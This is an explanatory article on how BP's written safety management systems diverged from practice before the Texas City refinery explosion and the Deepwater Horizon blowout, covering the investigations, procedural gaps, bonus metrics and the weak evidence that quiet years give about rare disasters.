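# Paper safety management systems at BP Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

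## BP's safety commitments, the two accidents and the investigations

A safety management system is the set of written policies, duties, procedures, reports and audits by which a company says it controls hazards. A paper safety system is one that exists in documents but does not govern what people do. The oil company BP had a detailed safety management system in force when an explosion at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in March 2005. It had introduced a successor by April 2010, when its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and 11 people died on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Investigators found that practice differed from the documents, and that the documents sometimes left out the most important hazards. The question of how much outsiders can learn from written safety commitments now also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers publish safety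 frameworks stating the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will then apply.

### Process safety and the parts of a safety management system

Personal safety is the prevention of individual injuries such as falls, burns and vehicle accidents. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases of hazardous material from industrial plant. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP appointed after Texas City and which is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, explained why success at one does not bring success at the other. A personal hazard tends to be close to the worker, and a few simple measures can control it, such as a machine guard, protective equipment and some training. A process hazard arises from a whole system of vessels, pipes and pumps, and controlling it takes many safeguards at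 once, including alarms, physical barriers, procedures, supervision and experienced operators. A company can therefore reduce falls and strains while its alarms deteriorate. The panel found that injury rates at BP's five US refineries had not been a guide to their process safety.

The same difference affects measurement. A lagging indicator, such as the injury rate, measures harm or failure that has already happened. A leading indicator, such as the share of inspections done on time, measures whether safeguards are working. Falls are common, so lagging indicators give managers some information about the risk of falling. Major process accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so a count of past ones does little to predict the next. Leading indicators are more useful for these accidents, though the Baker Panel cautioned that equipment can fail even when its inspections are up to date.

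US law prescribes much of a refinery's safety management system. The process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, has 14 elements that are meant to build on one another. A team first carries out a process hazard analysis, in which it examines how a unit could deviate from normal, what would cause each deviation, what would follow and which safeguards are in place. Maintenance staff then test and repair those safeguards. Written procedures tell operators how to run the unit. Before anyone alters equipment or a procedure, a management of change review must examine the hazards this would create; the Texas City refinery's own rules also required a review for staffing changes. Every three years, auditors check that the procedures are adequate and that people follow them. The audit findings become action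 items, which are corrective tasks with an owner and a due date.

A failure early in the safety management process can undermine the steps that follow. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the federal investigation report on Texas City, contains an example. A 1993 hazard analysis named the level instruments on a distillation tower as the safeguard against overfilling. The refinery never added them to its list of critical instruments, so their maintenance suffered. Investigators found no record of work on the tower's level transmitter in the five years before the explosion.

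### What BP had in writing before 2005

BP's main safety document was "Getting Health, Safety, and the Environment Right" (GHSER), a company-wide policy dating from 1997. The accompanying guide for managers listed 91 mandatory expectations, which covered personal safety and some parts of process safety. Business unit leaders, the top managers of BP's free-standing commercial units, were responsible for meeting them. A refinery such as Texas City was normally one such unit. BP's corporate center, known as BP Group, wrote and monitored the policy, and the refineries carried it out.

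GHSER also required the refining business to report deaths, injuries, illnesses, days away from work, oil spills and chemical releases, but it called for no explicit indicators of process safety. Each business unit leader was supposed to send an annual assurance report to BP's chief executive. In practice, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found, these senior managers had come to send it only to the staff of the vice president for refining, who merged it with the other refineries' reports before passing it on.

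In May 2001 BP Group added a standard devoted to process safety, under the title "Process Safety/Integrity Management". It set minimum requirements for preventing catastrophic releases and singled out eight elements of GHSER:

- hazard evaluation
- management of change
- mechanical integrity
- protective systems
- competent personnel
- incident investigation
- emergency response
- performance management and assurance

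On paper, the standard filled much of the gap left by GHSER's reporting rules, but it had little effect at Texas City. The refinery reviewed the standard and concluded that its existing program already covered every element and needed no changes. It could do so because BP's group standards specified what each business must have in place but not how to develop or implement it. The Baker Panel considered them closer to principles than to specific directions.

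The reach of such documents depended on BP's philosophy of delegation, set out in its 2003 "Management Framework". Business unit leaders had wide latitude to run their units and were accountable for the results, including profit and safety. Head office supported them through specialist functions and peer groups, and individual performance contracts motivated them. Under the framework, managers could delegate authority but not accountability, which always rested with a single named person. Senior leaders monitored the business but supervised only their direct reports. The board set only general limits on the chief executive regarding safety, requiring him to take the health, safety and environmental consequences of his actions into account.

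This arrangement can be defended, because a refinery manager knows the plant better than executives in London do, and a single accountable person cannot shift responsibility to a committee. But it also makes safety depend heavily on each manager and how they interpret the policy. Texas City had eight plant managers between 2000 and the time of the Baker Panel's report. It had also lost a central check on local decisions. Amoco, the American oil company that owned the refinery before merging with BP in 1999, had a central process safety group that issued detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. BP dismantled that structure after the merger and gave many of its functions to the business segments. Former Amoco refineries kept using the old Amoco engineering specifications, which nobody updated any more.

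### The two accidents

On March 23, 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting part of an isomerization unit, which raises the octane of gasoline components, after a month of maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower without drawing any off, while faulty instruments showed a low and falling level. The tower overfilled, and relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges. The drum's stack vented to the open air and had no flare to burn off the discharge. Liquid shot from the stack and evaporated as it fell, forming a vapor cloud that a backfiring diesel pickup most likely ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum. Local authorities ordered 43,000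 people to stay indoors, and financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

The Macondo well lay about 50 miles off Louisiana. BP held the lease and was responsible for the well's design, and the drilling contractor Transocean owned and operated the Deepwater Horizon. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes how, on April 20, 2010, the crew was plugging the well so that a production facility could return to it later. Cement at the bottom was supposed to hold back the oil and gas, but it had not sealed. BP and Transocean personnel misread the test that should have revealed this. They then removed the heavy drilling mud whose weight had been holding back the oil and gas, which flowed upward for almost an hour before anyone noticed. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of sealing devices on the sea floor, oil and gas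 had already passed it. An automatic system designed to cut the drillpipe and seal the well also failed. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, counting only those who went straight to hospital. The rig sank, and an estimated 4 million barrels escaped into the sea.

### Who investigated, and with what access

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents. It can examine regulators' performance but is not a regulator itself. Its investigators reached Texas City the morning after the explosion. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted 370 interviews, tested the instruments and recovered electronic data from five years of earlier startups. The board modeled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had looked for organizational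 as well as technical causes. It therefore examined BP's executives in London and OSHA as well as the control room. Its final report, published in March 2007, is the main source on what caused the explosion.

BP set up the Baker Panel after the CSB, worried by two further serious incidents at Texas City that summer, urged its board in August 2005 to commission an independent review. The panel's 11 members included specialists in process safety, a union safety official and a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program. Under their charter, they were to assess the effectiveness of BP's corporate oversight of safety at all five of its US refineries and the state of its safety culture. They were not to apportion blame or duplicate the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. It is therefore a mistake to cite the panel on why the tower overfilled, but it is the better authority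 on whether Texas City was an exception. The panel found significant process safety problems at all five refineries.

BP voluntarily gave the panel broad access. The panel read documents, inspected refineries, interviewed staff and surveyed the workforce, but it could not issue subpoenas and took no testimony under oath. BP's lawyers sat in on the interviews with senior managers. BP withheld privileged documents, individual performance contracts, some email and a small number of papers it considered sensitive, although it described the substance of some of these orally. It also commented on the draft's factual accuracy. None of this seems to have softened the findings much. Two other limits matter more to readers of the report. The panel made its assessment in 2006, when BP had already begun making changes, and it had no comparable data on other companies, so it could not say whether BP was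 better or worse than its competitors.

OSHA also investigated Texas City and identified more than 300 violations, which BP settled for $21 million, a record at the time. An internal BP team led by the executive John Mogford published its own account in December 2005.

More bodies investigated Macondo than Texas City. President Obama set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill in May 2010 to look for the root causes and propose ways to prevent future spills. The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator ran a joint investigation, the National Academy of Engineering did a study, and BP and Transocean each produced a report. The CSB began its investigation only in July 2010, after members of Congress asked it to apply what it had learned about BP at Texas City. BP cooperated, but Transocean, which had the most witnesses on the rig, disputed the board's jurisdiction and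 did not fully comply with its subpoenas. The resulting court fight lasted years.

Because of the delay, the CSB's report of April 2016 draws on a fuller record of the relationship between BP's safety system and Transocean's than the reports of 2010 and 2011. The two companies, fearing legal liability, had limited what they told the earlier inquiries. From 2013 onward, litigation over the spill released documents and depositions that those inquiries had not seen, and a trial in 2016 added testimony from rig workers who had previously invoked their right to silence.

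### Four gaps between documents and practice

"The company did not follow its own rules" is the usual summary of both accidents, and it runs together four different failures.

Even a hazard analysis that is followed perfectly does not protect against a hazard it omits. Teams at Texas City analyzed the isomerization unit in 1993 and revised the analysis in 1998 and 2003. They listed instruments that guarded against a high level in the tower, but according to the CSB they never identified that overfilling it would send liquid through the relief valves into the blowdown drum and up the stack. The revisions also did not address three earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic.

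A rule is ignored when it covers the hazard but people do not follow it. The Texas City refinery required a management of change review before anyone placed an occupied trailer on the site, but in January and February 2005 staff put nine trailers beside the isomerization unit without a review.

An empty form records a task that nobody did. During the March 23 startup, a trainee signed off numerous steps on his trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had completed them. One step called for adequate staffing, but the CSB found no sign that anyone had analyzed or even discussed staffing that day. This gap is the hardest to see from outside because the file looks the same as it would if the work had been done.

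Staff did open a review for a tenth trailer in September 2004, and correctly noted that it needed a siting analysis because it would stand within 350 feet of a process unit. Nobody on the team knew how to do the analysis, and they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead. Contractors moved in that November before the review's action items were closed, which the rules forbade. The unit's superintendent never approved the change.

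An uncovered site is one where the company has not yet brought the document into force or one that falls outside the document's scope. After Texas City, BP replaced GHSER with the Operating Management System (OMS). The CSB found that BP did not apply OMS requirements to the Deepwater Horizon. It could have done so through its contract with Transocean or through a bridging document, an agreement that aligns the safety management systems of an oil company and its drilling contractor. Before Macondo, US rules also did not require offshore operators to have a documented safety management program for their wells.

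## How work at Texas City departed from written procedure

The crew that restarted the isomerization unit on March 23, 2005, departed from the written startup procedure at several points, as nearly every startup crew had in the previous five years. Managers also skipped reviews and put off equipment replacements that the refinery's own rules required. Some of the broken rules did not fit the plant, but others would have worked if people had followed them.

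### The startup of March 23, 2005

The tower that overfilled, the raffinate splitter, separated a gasoline ingredient into a light part, which left the top as vapor, and a heavy part, which left the bottom as liquid. Some of the heavy liquid circulated through a furnace and back into the tower to keep it hot. The rest went to storage through a level control valve. The 170-foot tower normally held about six and a half feet of liquid. Its level transmitter, which supplied the reading in the control room, covered a five-foot span that ended about nine feet from the bottom. Operators could not tell how much liquid the tower held once the level rose above that point.

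The written procedure required staff to test the alarms and instruments and go over the steps with the crew before startup. Operators then had to fill the tower until the transmitter read 50 percent and set the level control valve to automatic so that liquid would start flowing out to storage. They were to heat the tower by no more than 50°F an hour, up to 275°F. BP's guidelines also called for experienced supervisors or technical staff to assist during startups. Amoco had concluded in 1996, from 15 years of data, that incidents were 10 times more likely during a startup than in normal operation.

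The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that most of these preparations did not happen. Supervisors knew that the level transmitter needed repair but postponed the job until after the startup because the maintenance schedule left no time. On March 22, a supervisor stopped technicians who were testing the critical alarms, saying the unit was already starting up, and then initialed the step as complete. Operators had also told a supervisor that a pressure control valve would not move, but that supervisor signed a statement that all the control valves worked.

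An operator on the night shift began filling the tower at about 2:15 a.m. He did not use the procedure or record which steps he had completed. He stopped when the transmitter read 99 percent and the liquid had reached about 13 feet. One high-level alarm sounded. A second, independent alarm should have sounded at 7.9 feet but did not, and nobody noticed. Supervisors then halted the startup until the day shift, although the procedure covered only a continuous startup. The operator left about an hour before his shift ended, and the only note for the day crew in the control room logbook was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with."

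Shift directors left a meeting that morning with the understanding that the raffinate section would not start, because the storage tanks seemed to be full, but nobody told the operators. The one supervisor with experience of the unit arrived more than an hour late, received no handover and told the crew to go ahead. Operators then misunderstood one another about where to send the products. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, closed the level control valve because he believed he should not send heavy raffinate to storage. Feed resumed at 9:51 a.m. at about 20,000 barrels a day. At 10:47 the supervisor left because of a family emergency, and no one who knew the unit took over.

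The investigators later calculated how much liquid was really in the tower:

| Time | Level shown in the control room | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| About 3:30 a.m. | 99% (9 feet) | 13 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (8.7 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

The reading fell while the level rose because the transmitter measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged body. Once liquid covered the body completely, the reading could go no higher, but it could still fall as the liquid heated and became less dense. At the temperature of the tower's base that day, a completely submerged transmitter would have shown 78 percent, which is what the screen showed at 1:04. Technicians needed the right density to calibrate the instrument. The data sheet that should have supplied it dated from 1975,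 when the tower was part of a different process, and was kept in an engineer's office where technicians did not normally see it.

Little else in the control room could have shown that the level reading was wrong. The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed, so a falling reading looked normal to him. A faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving through the closed valve. Flow into and out of the unit appeared on separate screens, and the system did not calculate the difference. The sight glass, a window on the side of the tower for checking the level by eye, had for years been too dirty to use.

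By 12:41 p.m. the rising liquid had compressed the remaining nitrogen and raised the pressure. The crew thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it often had before, and vented gas to the blowdown drum. The board operator, worried that nothing was leaving the tower, began to open the level control valve, and heavy raffinate finally flowed out at 12:59. At first this made matters worse, because the hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. An animated reconstruction in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP American Refinery Explosion Public Meeting* (2007) showed the feed's temperature jumping by more than 150 degrees. The liquid in the tower began to boil and swell, and at 1:14 it spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the outside to the relief valves, 148 feet below. The weight of the liquid forced the valves open. In six minutes they released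 about 51,900 gallons toward a drum and stack that could hold 22,800. Part of the excess drained into the sewer, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the stack.

### What the earlier startups looked like

The refinery's computers kept data on 19 startups of the tower from April 2000 to March 2005, the last of which ended in the explosion. The liquid level rose beyond the transmitter's range in 15 startups and stayed there for more than an hour in eight. The pressure exceeded its alarm point in 14. The level stayed within the transmitter's range and the pressure within the alarm limits in only one startup. Nobody had treated any of the first 18 startups as abnormal or investigated them.

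During the last startup, the temperature rose by 73°F an hour between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. This was well above the permitted 50°F an hour, but the rate had exceeded 100°F an hour in most startups and 150°F in six. A manager who knew the unit's history would have seen little to worry about in the heating. The fatal departure from procedure was feeding the tower for three hours with the outlet shut.

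Operators filled the tower high during startups because its level swung sharply, about three times per startup on average. If the level dropped too far, the flow from the bottom of the tower to the furnace would stop, and the furnace tubes could overheat. An automatic trip protected the tubes by cutting off the fuel, but it also halted the startup. Operators therefore kept extra liquid in the tower and ran the level control valve by hand until the swings subsided. The board operator on March 23 could not recall a startup in which the level had been as low as 50 percent.

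The alarm records support this explanation. Over the 19 startups, the tower's level exceeded the high-level alarm point 65 times and was above it for more than 50 hours. The low-level alarm went off nine times, for about five hours in total. Operators understood the danger of a low level and tried to avoid it, but nobody had explained the danger of a high level to them. BP's two-day troubleshooting course did not discuss the consequences of overfilling a tower, and the unit's safe operating limits did not include a maximum level for this tower. Yet in February 1994, another tower in the same unit had filled with liquid while a faulty transmitter gave its operators misleading readings, and its relief valves had released a large amount of vapor through the same blowdown stack.

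Each startup that ended without harm also made the informal method look safer. The Baker Panel warned in general terms that a long period without a process accident can breed complacency, and that workers and supervisors may come to rely on past practice. The psychologist James Reason, whom the CSB cites, calls departures from procedure "necessary violations" when people cannot get the job done without them.

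It is less clear whether this departure was strictly necessary. One startup stayed within range, so it was possible, and engineers might have been able to reduce the swings. They could also have raised the target level after a proper hazard review and installed an instrument that measured higher up the tower. But crews so rarely managed to keep the rule that it did not describe how the unit ran, and ordering them to obey it would not have stopped the swings.

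### How managers kept the gap open

Texas City managers certified the startup procedure every year as up to date and complete, but it was neither. It did not reflect that the tower's relief valves had been reset to open at about 40 pounds per square inch instead of 70, or that the unit used one of its vessels differently. It gave no advice on the swings in level. It included the step of opening the valve to storage without explaining why this mattered for safety, and it did not require operators to compare the flow into the tower with the flow out. Its opening lines described it as "a guide", although federal rules treat operating procedures as required instructions.

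Managers also let operators and supervisors add, change or delete steps in the procedure as they worked, or mark a step "N/A" ("not applicable") and do something else. These changes required a management of change review, but none took place. A review would have given engineers a reason to ask what happened when the level rose above the transmitter's range. They might still have missed the danger, since the unit's earlier hazard analyses had not identified it.

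Managers could also have noticed the deviations in the computer records. Supervisors and engineers had access to this data but told the investigators that they had not known about the deviations. The refinery had an "operating envelope" program meant to bring such data to their attention by comparing readings with preset limits. A serious deviation was supposed to trigger an incident report, or a management of change review if it was repeated or prolonged. But nobody had ever switched on the program's reporting feature. Even if it had been on, it would not have reported high levels in the tower, because nobody had set an upper limit for them.

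Refinery managers nevertheless cited the operating envelope program in their safety assurance reports to BP Group as an important way of controlling risk. An executive in London who read those reports could reasonably have concluded that Texas City was monitoring its operating limits automatically. The program existed and its data were real, but it had no function to alert a manager, and a report that only listed the refinery's safety programs could not show that.

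Even when staff carried out a management of change review, BP did not always act on its recommendations. A 1999 review recommended an additional board operator for startups and shutdowns of the isomerization unit. A 2001 review, held when managers gave the same operator a third unit to run, repeated the recommendation. It also included an action item to consider requiring a dedicated supervisor, with a target date of December 2001. That item was still open when the CSB reported in 2007. On March 23 one person was running all three units, which by BP's own assessment took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when everything was running normally.

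The 2001 review had also called for a training simulator or regular drills in which crews would talk through emergencies. In April 2003 someone closed this item by recording that a drill program existed, but training audits in 2003 and 2004 found no evidence of one. The 2004 audit also found that only a quarter of the unit's operators received annual appraisals, although the person responsible for appraisals had recorded the figure as 100 percent.

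Consultants from Telos, who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion, described a "check the box" tendency, in which people ticked an item and then forgot about it. The CSB adopted the phrase and found the same habit in engineering, maintenance and the control room. A safety review of the relief system dismissed overfilling as "not a credible scenario" because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm, the same instruments that the refinery had left off its list of critical instruments. Maintenance staff could close a job in the computer system without doing the work. Records show several closed repair orders for the high-level alarm that failed on March 23, but workers said nobody had completed the repairs.

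### The safeguards that managers skipped

The tower could have overfilled without killing anyone. Three further rules covered who could be nearby and where the liquid would go, and managers and engineers, not the control board operator, were responsible for them.

The refinery required a formal pre-startup safety review after any maintenance shutdown. A technical team led by the operations superintendent had to check the instruments, alarms, procedures and training. Someone also had to certify that all nonessential people had left the unit and neighboring units, and senior managers, including the refinery's operations manager, had to authorize the startup. Nobody carried out any part of this review on the isomerization unit, because the process safety coordinator for the area did not know that it applied. The contractors still around the unit had no part in starting it. The refinery had been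 applying the policy to other startups for two years, although the document was still marked "For Comment" and BP formally adopted it only after the explosion.

Managers had chosen the site of the contractors' trailers for convenience, since it lay across the road from another unit under maintenance, and in 2002 they had installed utility connections there for trailers. The failures in reviewing the trailers, described above, were partly failures to follow the rules, but the rules were also weak. They did not prohibit placing a trailer closer than 350 feet, but only required a siting analysis, for which someone had to consult a workbook inherited from Amoco. In September 2004, the same month in which staff reviewed the first trailer, the refinery's process safety manager received an email about the workbook's limitations, forwarded from BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana. It raised concerns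 about how the workbook treated the damage a vapor cloud explosion could do to a trailer, and about how it averaged a few crowded months over a whole year. The refinery dismissed these concerns because its checklist called for a distance of 350 feet, at which the risk of death was very low, but the checklist did not keep trailers that far away.

A correct analysis would have counted the cluster of trailers as a single building, as the workbook instructed, and so included everyone inside. It still might not have led BP to move the trailers. The CSB compared the damage on March 23 with the predictions of Amoco's workbook and the industry guideline it was based on, and found that both underestimated the danger to people in trailers. After the explosion, BP replaced the method with exclusion zones, which keep occupied trailers out of any area that a blast could reach.

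The blowdown drum is a clearer case of neglect. Its basic design dated from the 1950s, and an Amoco safety standard first issued in 1977, which BP later adopted, prohibited new systems that vented to the open air. Refineries had to convert existing ones to a flare or a closed system when they outgrew them or "when major modifications are made to the existing facility". The CSB identified three occasions that should have triggered a conversion:

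- In 1985 the refinery converted the tower to its present use.
- In 1997 it replaced the corroded drum and stack with similar equipment.
- In 2003 corrosion left the drum unable to cool hot discharges as designed.

BP managers argued that the 1997 work was a "replacement in kind" and therefore did not count as a major modification. The standard contained no such exemption, and investigators found no record that anyone had relied on one before the explosion. The term "major modifications" is open to interpretation, but another Amoco specification, issued in 1998, stated plainly that blowdown systems should discharge to a flare or a vapor recovery system. Refineries could deviate from this specification with approval, but the CSB found no evidence that Texas City had requested it.

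Cost explains most of the delay. In 1993 Amoco considered a $400 million project that would have replaced all such stacks, but decided not to fund it. In 2002 engineers designing a flare for a neighboring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the isomerization unit too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager said to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". Later that year another project included a possible flare connection to reduce benzene emissions. As the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, managers narrowed it to what environmental rules required and left the drum unchanged.

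The CSB documented eight serious incidents involving this blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004, six of which produced a flammable vapor cloud at or near ground level. Only three of the eight led to an investigation.

These departures needed different remedies. Until engineers dealt with the swings, stricter enforcement of the 50 percent level would probably have caused more furnace trips or led staff to initial more steps that nobody had followed. Staff needed to use the siting workbook properly, and its method needed improvement. Staff also had to know that the pre-startup review applied, and someone with a budget had to pay for the flare, but neither the review nor the flare standard needed redesign. After the explosion, BP publicly pledged to eliminate the 17 open-air blowdown systems for flammable materials that it counted at its five US refineries.

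### Was it operator error?

BP's internal investigation emphasized that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion. This is hard to dispute for the tower itself, because liquid would have flowed out if the board operator had set the valve to automatic at 50 percent. He kept feeding the tower even though he knew the valve was closed.

At the CSB's public meeting in March 2007, investigators said that people had failed to follow procedures in all three events that were necessary for the 15 deaths to occur: the overfilling of the tower, the release of liquid into the open air and the placing of occupied trailers nearby. But they argued that this did not explain why the events occurred. Drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, they called human error a starting point for an investigation, not its conclusion. The written report quotes the engineer Trevor Kletz, who said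 that blaming accidents on human failing is like blaming falls on gravity, which is true but does not help to prevent them.

Crews in earlier startups had mostly behaved as this one did, which is evidence against blaming the accident on one careless crew. Retraining or replacing the people on duty would have left the next crew with the same procedure, the same swings in level and the same faulty transmitter. The board operator also had his own safety rule of keeping the level within the transmitter's range, and his screen never showed it outside that range. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row on five or six hours of sleep a night. The CSB concluded from work schedules and sleep research that fatigue had probably impaired the crew's judgment, but it could not measure this directly.

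BP's argument also relied heavily on written procedures, which industry guidance ranks as the least reliable kind of safeguard because they depend on people making the right decision every time, including when they are tired or busy. The tower had no device to shut off the feed when the level rose too high. British regulators had recommended one after an overfilled tower led to an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, and had addressed the lessons to the industry, including BP.

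Still, earlier crews had departed from procedure in many of the same ways without causing an explosion, so habit cannot fully explain the accident. The outlet stayed closed for so long because of a misunderstood instruction that morning, and the experienced supervisor was away for most of the morning. The CSB described that day's deviations as similar to earlier ones but more serious. It did not set out to assign blame, so its findings do not establish how much any one operator was at fault.

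BP's claim that following procedures would have prevented the disaster applies at least as strongly to its managers. A proper pre-startup review would have cleared the contractors from the area. A flare system with a large enough drum would have caught the liquid and burned the vapor. Either would have protected the people in the trailers even if the board operator had made all the same mistakes.

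## How injury rates and bonuses hid the risk of explosion

BP's executives relied most on injury figures to judge safety at Texas City, where the recordable injury rate was about one third of the industry average. On March 17, 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". The refinery also tracked leaks and unfinished process safety work. Both were getting worse, but by then neither affected anyone's bonus.

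### What BP paid managers for

BP used annual performance contracts to judge its refineries and their leaders, and the results helped determine bonuses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight in these contracts, while health, safety and environment together usually counted for less than 20 percent. The safety targets covered deaths, days away from work, recordable injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety.

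Texas City also had a bonus scheme called the Variable Pay Plan, and refining executives in London approved its payouts. "Cost leadership" made up 50 percent of the bonus and safety 10 percent. For 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which is the yearly number of nonfatal injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid for every 100 full-time workers.

A refinery could therefore score well on safety in a year when people died there. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004, two from hot water and steam burns and one in a fall, but the site's bonuses still went up. The site manager told supervisors that their safety efforts had prompted the vice president for refining to raise the scores and "improve all of our payouts". BP did not change the measures in the contracts or the bonus plan after the deaths.

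These weights determined which shortfalls would reduce a manager's bonus that year, though they do not prove that any manager knowingly traded safety for money. Workers told the Telos consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about catastrophe. The consultants explained that individual injuries "counted" for or against managers during their own tenure, whereas the results of saving on maintenance might appear during someone else's. Managers could reasonably expect this, because the refinery changed its plant manager almost every year.

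BP had already identified this problem elsewhere. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, the company concluded that managers there had focused too much on short-term cost cutting, "reinforced by KPI's in performance contracts" (key performance indicators). In 2004 three BP process safety engineers published the lessons of Grangemouth for the industry. They recommended separate indicators for major hazards and warned that days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. One of the three was the process safety manager at Texas City, which still paid bonuses based on the injury rate.

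The focus on injuries also shaped the safety work. In 2004 Texas City expanded a program in which observers watched people at work and gave them immediate feedback on hazards and unsafe acts. The site trained nearly all employees and collected 48,000 observations that year. The program may well have prevented injuries, but it did not normally cover safety systems or what managers did, so an observer could correct a colleague who was not wearing goggles but would not have found out that a level transmitter needed repair.

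### The figures that did not count

Texas City's process safety group tracked several leading indicators, including equipment inspections, relief valve tests and the share of process safety action items closed on time. The group reported these figures, but BP did not include them in its GHSER measures, the refinery's contract or managers' personal contracts. Action item closure was part of the bonus formula until BP removed it in 2003. The closure rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, against a target of 90 percent. At the end of 2004, the rate for action items from incident investigations was 33 percent.

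The process safety manager linked the decline to the change in the bonus formula. This is plausible, and he was in a good position to judge, but the refinery was also short of money and staff in those years, so the figures alone cannot establish the cause. A high closure rate also did not guarantee that people had done the work, as the closed item on emergency drills had shown. Restoring the measure to the bonus formula would probably have led staff to close more items, some of them only on paper.

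Losses of containment, in which material escapes from the pipes and vessels meant to hold it, rose by 52 percent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Better reporting may account for part of the increase, since BP had stepped up its monitoring, but other evidence also suggested that equipment was failing. In 2004 Texas City ranked last among 29 Gulf Coast refineries, and 79th of 82 nationally, for the share of time its equipment was available to run. In August of that year the process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City had caused more than 90 percent of the process safety losses in BP's refining business so far in 2004, about $136 million. He added that process safety was easy to ignore because process safety accidents were infrequent.

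How much of this reached senior executives is less certain. Under GHSER, refineries reported oil spills of more than one barrel and chemical releases large enough that the authorities had to be notified. BP counted the spills as environmental performance, so a leak that could have caused a fire might appear only as pollution, or not at all. The Baker Panel found that BP merged the refineries' reports, so executives could not tell from them how any one refinery was doing. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety across the refining and marketing business and did not mention the three deaths at Texas City.

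Executives did have some warning. At a meeting of BP's refining leaders in September 2004, a presentation on process safety classed Texas City as high risk. The Baker Panel concluded that BP had some relevant data but "did not understand or accept" what it meant. The clearest evidence that the injury rate affected a decision is a statement by the vice president for health, safety and environment in refining. He said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

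### Why quiet years say little about rare disasters

The absence of an explosion so far was weak evidence that the refinery was safe, though managers might have taken comfort from it even without the injury figures. A simple calculation shows how weak such evidence is, using illustrative numbers that do not estimate the risk at any BP refinery.

Two plants can look the same from outside even if one averages an explosion every 50 years of operation and the other every 10. If explosions occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability that a plant avoids one for a given period is e^(−rate × years), where e is about 2.718. Over ten years, this is e^(−0.2), or 82 percent, for the first plant and e^(−1), or 37 percent, for the second.

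| Years of operation | Chance of no explosion at one per 50 years | Chance of no explosion at one per 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 6 | 89% | 55% |
| 10 | 82% | 37% |
| 30 | 55% | 5% |

The second plant is five times as dangerous, yet it has more than a one-in-three chance of going ten years without a major explosion. If an inspector at first thinks a plant is equally likely to be either type, one quiet year lowers the probability that it is the dangerous type only from 50 to 48 percent, and ten quiet years lower it only to 31 percent. By March 2005 BP had run Texas City for about six years, too short a time to infer much from the absence of a major explosion.

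Injuries are much more common than explosions. A workforce of 1,000 with an injury rate of 1 per 100 can expect about ten recordable injuries a year. If the rate doubled, it could expect 20. At the old rate, chance would produce 20 or more injuries less than once in a hundred years. Managers can therefore learn within a year or so whether a campaign against falls is working, which helps explain why companies like injury rates.

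Combining records from several plants helps estimate the risk only if the plants are alike. Five similar refineries accumulate 50 years of operation in a decade. If each averaged one explosion every 10 years, at least one explosion in that decade would be almost certain. But the Baker Panel found that each of BP's five US refineries had its own process safety culture, so a good record at four would not have meant that the fifth was safe. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. If maintenance is getting worse, the plant is more dangerous now than it was during the years without an explosion.

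Because explosions are rare, companies can instead count more common events that could lead to one. The number of leaks a year at Texas City rose from 399 to 607, a far larger increase than chance would normally produce. The refinery's computers also had records of how often the liquid in the tower had risen above the transmitter's range. Such counts cannot give the probability of an explosion, because most leaks and high levels end harmlessly. But unlike counts of injuries such as sprained ankles, they cover the equipment and operations involved in process accidents.

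### Do injury rates predict process accidents?

Investigators have listed many plants that had good injury records before a disaster. In 1989, 23 workers died at a chemical plant owned by Phillips, a company that had worked several million hours without a lost-time injury. In 2010, an explosion killed seven people at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a few weeks after the refinery won a national safety award. These cases show that a plant with a low injury rate can still have a disaster, but not whether such plants have fewer disasters than others, because the lists include only plants that had one.

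Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) tested this directly in *Linking OII and RMP data*. They matched the injury and illness rates that US companies had reported to OSHA with the accident histories that facilities holding dangerous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency. They found both records for 1,086 facilities between 1996 and 2000. One of the researchers, Isadore Rosenthal, also served on the Baker Panel.

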